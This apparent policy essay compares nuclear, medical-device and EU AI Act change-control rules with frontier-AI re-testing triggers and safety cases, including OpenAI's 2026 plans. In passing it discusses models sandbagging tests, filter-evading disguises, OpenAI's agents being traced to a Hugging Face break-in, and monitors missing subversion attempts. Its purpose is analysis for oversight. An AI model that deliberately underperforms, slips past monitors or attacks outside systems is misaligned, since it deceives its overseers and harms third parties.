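The rule also covers operating procedures, and tests that use a component outside its design-basis limits, even if the component is unchanged. The operator may adjust part of its method of analysis if the results are conservative or essentially the same as before. It may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the intended use. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could freely adjust its test harness to bring out more of a model's ability, but would need approval to weaken the harness or replace it with one the regulator hadn't approved.

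People can disagree about what counts as "more than minimal." When the NRC rewrote the rule in 1999, it explained that its staff and the industry had interpreted the old version differently. In July 2026 it proposed letting operators use numerical risk results to show that an increase is minimal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). In the earlier fault tree, for example, the motor-driven pumps failed on 0.01 of demands and the turbine-driven pump on 0.03. If a change raised the motor-driven pumps' failure rate to 0.011, the chance of losing all the pumps would rise from 0.0003 to 0.00033. The operator can calculate this before making the change, but a developer has no comparable way to calculate which abilities a model will gain from fine-tuning.

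### Approving changes in advance

Makers of AI medical devices often want to retrain their software on new data. Without an agreed plan, they would need a new marketing submission each time they wanted to make a significant change, as McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A predetermined change control plan avoids this. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan contain three parts:

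1. the changes the maker intends to make
2. the methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them
3. an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then introduce the changes covered by the plan without another submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains which changes still need a new submission.

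For example, the plan for software that looks for bleeding in brain scans might let the maker retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that each version finds at least 184 of the 200 bleeds in a test set (these figures are invented). A version that passes can go straight to hospitals. To make the software look for tumours as well, the maker has to return to the FDA.

Such a plan needs a rule about failed versions. Software that finds 90% of bleeds in the long run has about a one-in-five chance of finding at least 184 out of 200. If the maker tested ten such versions and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is about 90%. Littlewood and Wright's warning about repeating a reactor software test until it succeeds applies here.

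The maker can write these tests because the device has one job. The developer of a general-purpose model could write a similar plan for monthly fine-tuning, with limits on harmful answers and on scores in hacking tests. But the tests would cover only the hazards already on the developer's list, so a new version could pass them all and still have an unlisted dangerous ability.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most advanced models, borrows from US aircraft certification. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to show that the model meets each one. An approved model would receive a deployment card stating the legal conditions of its use and the safety measures it needs after release. The card would serve as a baseline for judging later changes, much as the safety analysis report does for a reactor. *Certified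 Safe* acknowledges that it would be hard to write a complete list of requirements and to design reliable experiments for them.

### European rules on modified systems and models

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems, such as a finished product for sorting job applications, separately from the general-purpose models inside them. A company that makes a "substantial modification" to somebody else's high-risk system can take on the duties of its provider, the Act's term for whoever puts an AI product on the market. The same applies to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

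A product's purpose depends on how the provider presents it. datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, explains that a provider can't exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing or examples promote them. A regulator can compare a new use with what the provider has presented, much as it could compare a new use of a drug with the drug's label.

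CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that EU legislators have postponed these rules to late 2027 or 2028, and that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training. It chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount because a larger model takes more computation to train on the same amount of data.

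If a company doesn't know how many operations were used to train the original model and can't estimate the number, it uses a fixed limit. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the Act classes the original model as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. For example, if a model with systemic risk took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a company that knows this can use almost 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations to modify it before becoming a provider, while a company using the fixed limit can use only about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or one-fiftieth as much.

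The new provider of an ordinary model has to document only its own modification. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the new provider takes on the full duties for such models and must notify the European Commission. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the threshold is high enough to exempt most fine-tuning. It adds that the guidelines aren't legally binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

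Computation is a convenient measure because companies can usually count it, but it is a poor guide to new abilities. Toolformer's fine-tuning produced a more than 20-fold gain on some tasks with only about one three-hundredth of the threshold computation. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and expects more to do so as modifiers use more computation.

The threshold also doesn't apply to the original developer. The law firm Orrick writes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that any further training by that developer, however extensive, is part of the same model's life. The developer therefore keeps its existing duties and has to look elsewhere to learn when it must test the model again.

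### When developers test again

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points throughout a model's life. Companies choose these points themselves but must justify them in their frameworks. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development, wider access for users, more computation for each answer, or new tools and permissions.

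If the lighter tests, monitoring after release or serious incidents give cause for concern, the developer must test more thoroughly or repeat the full assessment. It must also carry out a full assessment before release, and again when certain conditions require it to update its model report, where it explains the assessment to the AI Office. It can reuse any earlier work that still applies.

Anthropic's policy once had two numerical triggers for a new assessment. One was a fourfold rise in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better training methods. The other was six months of accumulated enhancements, which covered improvements that didn't come from a larger training run. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, and by July the new one relied on a strong argument for safety. This avoids treating a fourfold rise as meaningful when nobody knows how it affects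 a particular ability. But it is much harder for an outsider to judge whether an argument has weakened enough to need new tests than to check, given the figures, whether effective compute has risen fourfold.

Other companies' triggers are also hard to check. The version of Google DeepMind's framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed refers to monitoring after release but doesn't specify what evidence the company will use. OpenAI's new monitoring rule covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI has to know how capable each model is, and a change to a model may have made earlier measurements of it obsolete.

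Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks qualify important actions with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". A California law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating them. It will be difficult to fine a developer for not repeating its tests if it promised to repeat them only "as appropriate".

### Three changes to one model

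These rules are easier to compare with an example. Suppose a developer sells access to a model that finds and repairs faults in programs. The developer then fine-tunes the model and replaces the old weights. An outside company builds a scaffold that lets the model try attacks on copies of a program and learn from failures. A stranger posts a prompt that makes the model much better at finding security holes.

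The table includes Anthropic's old triggers and a hypothetical version of the reactor rule, adapted for AI developers. It leaves out substantial modification, which applies only if the model becomes part of a high-risk system.

| Rule | New weights | Outside scaffold | Stranger's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's one-third test | Doesn't apply to the original developer | Not triggered, because nobody trains the model | Not triggered, for the same reason |
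| Code of Practice | Lighter tests if the change reaches a trigger point | Lighter tests if the developer has set a trigger for new tools; otherwise depends on monitoring | Depends on monitoring |
| Anthropic's former triggers | Full tests after a fourfold rise, or with other enhancements after six months | Included after six months if testers know about it | Included after six months if testers know about it |
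| Reactor rule, applied to the developer | The developer checks the change before making it | Checked only if the developer adopts the scaffold | Not checked |

The developer is clearly responsible for the new weights. It made the change, has the old version for comparison and can delay the new one until the tests are finished.

Responsibility is less clear if a customer does the fine-tuning. Under the Commission's guidelines, control of the weights may help determine who modified the model, so a customer who fine-tunes through the developer's online service may not count as the modifier. A customer who downloads public weights and trains them with 1% of the original computation has modified the model but stays far below the threshold for becoming responsible. The Commission holds modifiers responsible for larger changes because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how those changes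 affect risk. That suggests the developer should foresee what smaller modifications might do, although it may never hear of them.

The company that builds the scaffold knows what it has made, but it doesn't become the model's provider. It may be the provider of a new AI system, with heavier duties if the system is high-risk. Under the Code, the model's developer remains responsible for the risk from combining the model with the scaffold, and should take reasonably foreseeable software and computing resources into account. This is sensible for a common type of scaffold, since the developer can build a similar one and test the model inside it. It is less helpful for a scaffold that works in a new way, because the one-third test doesn't require the outside company to tell the developer about it.

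In the third case, nobody has altered the model or the software around it. The stranger isn't a provider and may not even know that the prompt is dangerous. The developer is responsible for noticing the discovery through its monitoring, and has a reasonable chance of doing so if the prompt spreads on public forums. If the stranger shares it only with a criminal group, unusual requests may be the developer's only sign of it. If the developer had published the weights, those requests would not have reached its servers.

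### Change, calendar or evidence from use

Requiring a new assessment whenever a model changes works best when whoever makes the change also has to assess it. This rule lets the developer test the changed model before anyone is exposed to it, but doesn't cover abilities that outsiders discover after release. It can also be expensive. If a full assessment cost €1 million (an invented figure) and the developer updated its model weekly, assessments would cost €52 million a year.

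The developer could require a full assessment only for larger changes, but small ones add up. The reactor rule has the same problem, because operators compare each change with a safety report that already includes the effects of earlier ones. If the NRC accepted a 5% rise in an accident's frequency as minimal, ten such changes in succession would raise the frequency by 63%. An AI developer should therefore compare each new version with the last one it fully assessed, so that the comparison covers all the small changes since then.

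A fixed schedule is simpler to enforce, since anyone can see when a test is overdue. It also gives the developer a reason to look for new scaffolds and prompts when the model hasn't changed. If discoveries occur at random times, the next annual assessment will begin six months after a discovery on average. Quarterly assessments reduce this delay to six weeks but cost four times as much, and some of that money pays for testing models whose abilities haven't changed. Testers may also miss the discovery at every assessment if they keep using the same tests and scaffold.

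Evidence from use can reveal changes that nobody reported, but usually only after somebody has benefited from them or suffered harm. The delay depends on how much the developer examines. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 uses a new technique, and reviewers read 10,000 conversations a day at random. Their chance of seeing the technique on a given day is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%,

so they would wait about ten and a half days on average. If they recognised its importance only half the time, the wait would be about 20 days. Reviewers who look only for known hazards might never recognise it. Reading more conversations would shorten the delay, but would cost more and intrude further on users' privacy.

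The Code combines all three kinds of trigger and uses light tests to decide when a more intensive one is worthwhile. This resembles the first stage of change control at a reactor, where the operator identifies which changes need approval. But a reactor operator can examine the altered part directly, while an automated test suite can only measure what its designers thought to include.

When somebody publishes a promising scaffold or prompt, developers could also try it on every model they still offer, even if none of them has changed. For a developer with 20 models, five promising techniques a month would mean 100 short tests, which software could largely run. Developers could use a shared record of newly found abilities to decide what to try. They could reduce the work by retiring old models, but models with public weights would still need testing because people can keep using them after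 developers stop supporting them.

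## Can a safety case stand when the list of abilities is incomplete?

A developer can use new test results only if it knows which of its earlier conclusions they affect. Engineers track this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them.

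Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argue that developers of the most advanced models should write safety cases too. The developer writes the case, a reviewer checks it, and whoever decides on the release relies on it. Everyone treats the system as unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues expect that spelling out the reasoning will make gaps easier to spot. A safety case also lets developers choose methods that suit a particular model, whereas a fixed checklist might soon be out of date. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, though most practitioners consider them effective.

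### A safety case for one attack

Suppose a developer plans to offer a model online and wants to show that it can't materially help an unskilled attacker shut down a water company's pumps. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components. With invented figures, a short one might read:

- Scope: the model runs only on the developer's servers, and the case is valid for one year.
- Objective: the model does not materially help a person without hacking skills to stop the pumps.
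- Argument: the attack has five stages, and an attacker must complete them all. Neither the model nor an unskilled person can complete stage four, crossing from the office network to the pump controls.
- Evidence: security experts confirmed the five stages, and the model failed stage four in all 200 attempts on a practice network.

This is an inability argument, in which the model is considered safe because it couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues sketch one with a much more exact objective. They define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year that the system causes an event that kills 1,000 or more people. They offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim such a case would be sufficient.

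By the rule of three, 200 failures put the success rate below about 1.5% for the setup the testers used. But the argument is that the model can't complete stage four in any setup an attacker might use. That follows only if the testers brought out as much ability as an attacker could within the year, and this premise is missing from the case. Feakins and colleagues criticise a similar gap in a published template for cyber attacks, which places evidence directly under the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" without an argument for why that evidence is enough. The developer has to state the premise and also support it, for example with the share of deliberately hidden abilities that its testers recovered.

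Doubt about this one premise can outweigh everything else in the case. Suppose the risk is negligible if the argument is sound, but there is a 1% chance that the testers missed the ability. If they did, the model has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster with 1,000 deaths. The overall risk is then

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 per year,

which is 100 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. To get below the limit, the developer would have to be more than 99.99% sure that its testers had missed nothing. Experiments with password-locked models don't come close to justifying that much confidence.

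### Recording the doubts

People who write a safety case may look mainly for evidence that supports it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that safety cases distort people's reasoning in this way and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety engineers have a similar worry and use the term "paper safety" for a case that only confirms what its authors already believed. Charles Haddon-Cave described the problem in his review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which killed 14 people in Afghanistan in 2006.

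Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing safety cases, counters this by requiring authors to search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. Authors can refute a defeater with evidence, remove it by changing the system or the argument, or accept it openly as a residual doubt. They should finish only when they believe no credible new information would change the conclusion.

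For the water company case, the record might look like this:

| Defeater | Developer's answer | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
| A better scaffold could get the model through stage four | The model failed with the three best public scaffolds | A new scaffold that does well on practice attacks |
| The model underperformed on purpose | Fine-tuning on experts' solutions brought no improvement | Signs that the model recognises tests |
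| Attackers could avoid stage four | Two outside experts looked for another route and found none | A real attack that used one |
| Thieves could take the weights and train the model further | None; the developer accepts this doubt | Evidence of a break-in |

The last column is the beginning of a dynamic safety case, an idea that Ibrahim Habli, one of Feakins's co-authors, worked on earlier with Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai. Engineers link the claims in the case to indicators they keep measuring while the system is in use, and decide in advance which readings will make them revisit a claim. If a reactor's case assumes that a pump fails to start once in 100 demands, and monthly tests show four failures in 100, the engineers must redo the calculation. The AI developer could test its model with new public scaffolds every month and reopen the case if the model completed stage four even once.

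Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a simpler trigger. The case allows for a year of expected gains from better scaffolds and prompts, and for some further training. Once actual gains exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. But one scaffold might bring more than a year's expected gains in a week, and the developer would learn this only by testing the model with that scaffold.

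### A new scaffold appears

Three months after release, researchers publish a scaffold that runs 20 copies of a model and lets them share a map of the network they are attacking. The developer tests the model with this scaffold in its monthly check, and the model completes stage four in 6 of 100 attempts.

Most of the safety case is still correct. The attack has the same five stages, and the model did fail 200 times with the older scaffolds. But the premise about elicitation is now false, so the failures no longer support the claim that the model can't complete stage four. An attacker who kept retrying would need about 17 attempts on average.

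The developer can block requests related to hacking while it prepares a new case. It would then argue that its safeguards stop such attacks, since it can no longer argue that the model is incapable of them. Buhl and colleagues expect that as models become more dangerous, developers will move to arguments like this one, or to arguments that a model won't use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. The new case would have its own defeaters. For example, a disguise that gets one request past the filter may also work for the next 50.

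This sequence depends on the scaffold being public. If a criminal group had built it and kept it private, the monthly check would have kept showing no successes, and the safety case would have stayed in force even though its main claim was false.

The scaffold might also make the model good at something unrelated, such as manipulating share prices. The water company case doesn't cover share prices, so none of its indicators would change. Even if the developer wrote a separate case for every attack on its list, it would have none for this one. To argue that the model is safe overall, it would also have to claim that no unlisted ability could cause comparable harm. A defeater for that claim is that users may discover such an ability, as they have discovered others in released models. The developer can't refute this, so it has to record a residual doubt. It can then explain how it searches for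 new abilities and how quickly it can restrict the model when it finds one.

### Controls from training to retirement

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases have departed from established practice. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of the decisions they made throughout its development, and a bird-strike test is one of many steps. Many AI safety cases instead start with a finished model and rest on tests that revealed nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues want the case to begin before training and continue until the model is retired. They add that none of the AI work they cite on the subject had been formally peer reviewed.

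To show the difference, they rework the argument for two hazards: a model that can help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing different ones. For each hazard, they set out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and the evidence for each control.

The paper addresses weapons with a series of partial remedies. The training text contains dangerous information, and there is too much text to remove all of it, so the developer trains the model on human feedback. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also teaches the model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. Some risk will remain, and a designated risk owner decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Under British safety regulation, the owner may stop when the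 cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Controls during development, such as filtering the training text, can work even against abilities that testers would miss. No prompt can make a model recall a procedure that it never encountered in training and can't work out for itself. This is a stronger reason for confidence than 200 failed attempts to elicit the procedure. But the developer must know which subjects to remove, and a scaffold with web search can supply the missing information later.

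The reworked case therefore depends less on final tests but still depends on a list of hazards. Its top claim is that the system will not lead to a catastrophe, but it covers only two hazards, which Feakins and colleagues describe as two of many. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but in a real case the developer would have to justify extending the argument from the hazards it had listed to all hazards.

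### Does reliability engineering transfer to AI?

The usual reason for bringing safety cases into AI is that other industries use them. Feakins and colleagues point out that this reason no longer applies if AI developers adopt the name without any of the techniques. The AI Now Institute, which researches the AI industry, more broadly accuses the field of borrowing the terms of safety engineering without their substance.

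The accusation is fair when a document lists claims and test results but doesn't explain how the results support the claims or how much risk its authors would accept. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, whose sketch sets a numerical limit on risk and states the conditions under which the case expires. Anthropic was also open about the gap in 2024, when it called its published safety cases sketches and wrote that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages and would ideally bound the probability of catastrophe.

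Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, sees a more basic obstacle. Engineers achieve high reliability because they have a specification of what a system should do and a deep understanding of how it works, and he says neither exists for general AI. He still thinks AI should meet the same standard of confidence. If he is right, and reviewers treat a model as unsafe until somebody shows it is safe, a developer that can't show this shouldn't release its model.

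Joshua Achiam of OpenAI disagrees, arguing that safety practices from other engineering professions would serve AI well and that AI safety researchers have been wrong to dismiss them. Much of this disagreement depends on which practices they have in mind. Nobody can draw a fault tree without knowing how the parts of a system connect, and nobody knows this about the abilities of a language model. But a company can require its staff to stop a test after a serious alarm without understanding the model. Such a rule might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI's staff had looked into an alert two weeks earlier and let the tests continue. That supports Achiam, but the rule would not have revealed what else OpenAI's agents could do, so Byrnes's objection holds on that point.

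One reply to Byrnes is that developers can make AI reliable at narrower tasks. Suppose the water company uses a language model to sort incoming emails into 12 folders. Engineers can specify the right folder for each type of email, test the model on past emails and write a simple program that discards any output except a folder number. They can list the main hazards, such as a report of contaminated water going into the folder for billing questions. The safety case doesn't need a full list of the model's abilities, provided that program works and the model has no other way to act. However, the case covers only sorting, so if the company later lets the same model answer the emails, it needs a new case with a much longer list of possible harms.

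### OpenAI's plan for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, two months after it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, OpenAI published guidelines for training its most advanced models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any such training run continues. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that these safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

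The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the proposed measures. Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. They should use partly trained models to attack their own sandboxes, and fix any weaknesses this reveals. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and use live monitors that can alert a person on call and automatically pause a run.

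The guidelines also cover how people make decisions, record dissent, investigate incidents and disclose them to the public. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist are among those who must give approval. He thinks adopting the guidelines in full would greatly improve current practice, but doubts that all the measures together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on lists of risks, and wants developers to count an attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it.

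OpenAI's commitment in September was limited. The company said the documents "should be required", which leaves open who would require them, and it was still writing the framework that would turn its guidelines into set practices. Without that framework, outsiders couldn't tell how strong the documents had to be to count as a safety case. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines also exclude deployment inside and outside the company. They therefore don't cover abilities that users discover after release.

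OpenAI went further in November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release to customers. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, so this check appears optional.

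OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give them the same access as employees. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

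- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the one about detection. If monitors caught only one attempt in ten, a model could make five attempts and have a 59% chance of never being caught. Like the water company case, the claim about strong tests assumes that testers are good enough to bring out the behaviour. Even if Apollo confirms all four claims, a customer could use the model in an attack that nobody had listed. The model may help because the customer asked, without intending to deceive OpenAI.
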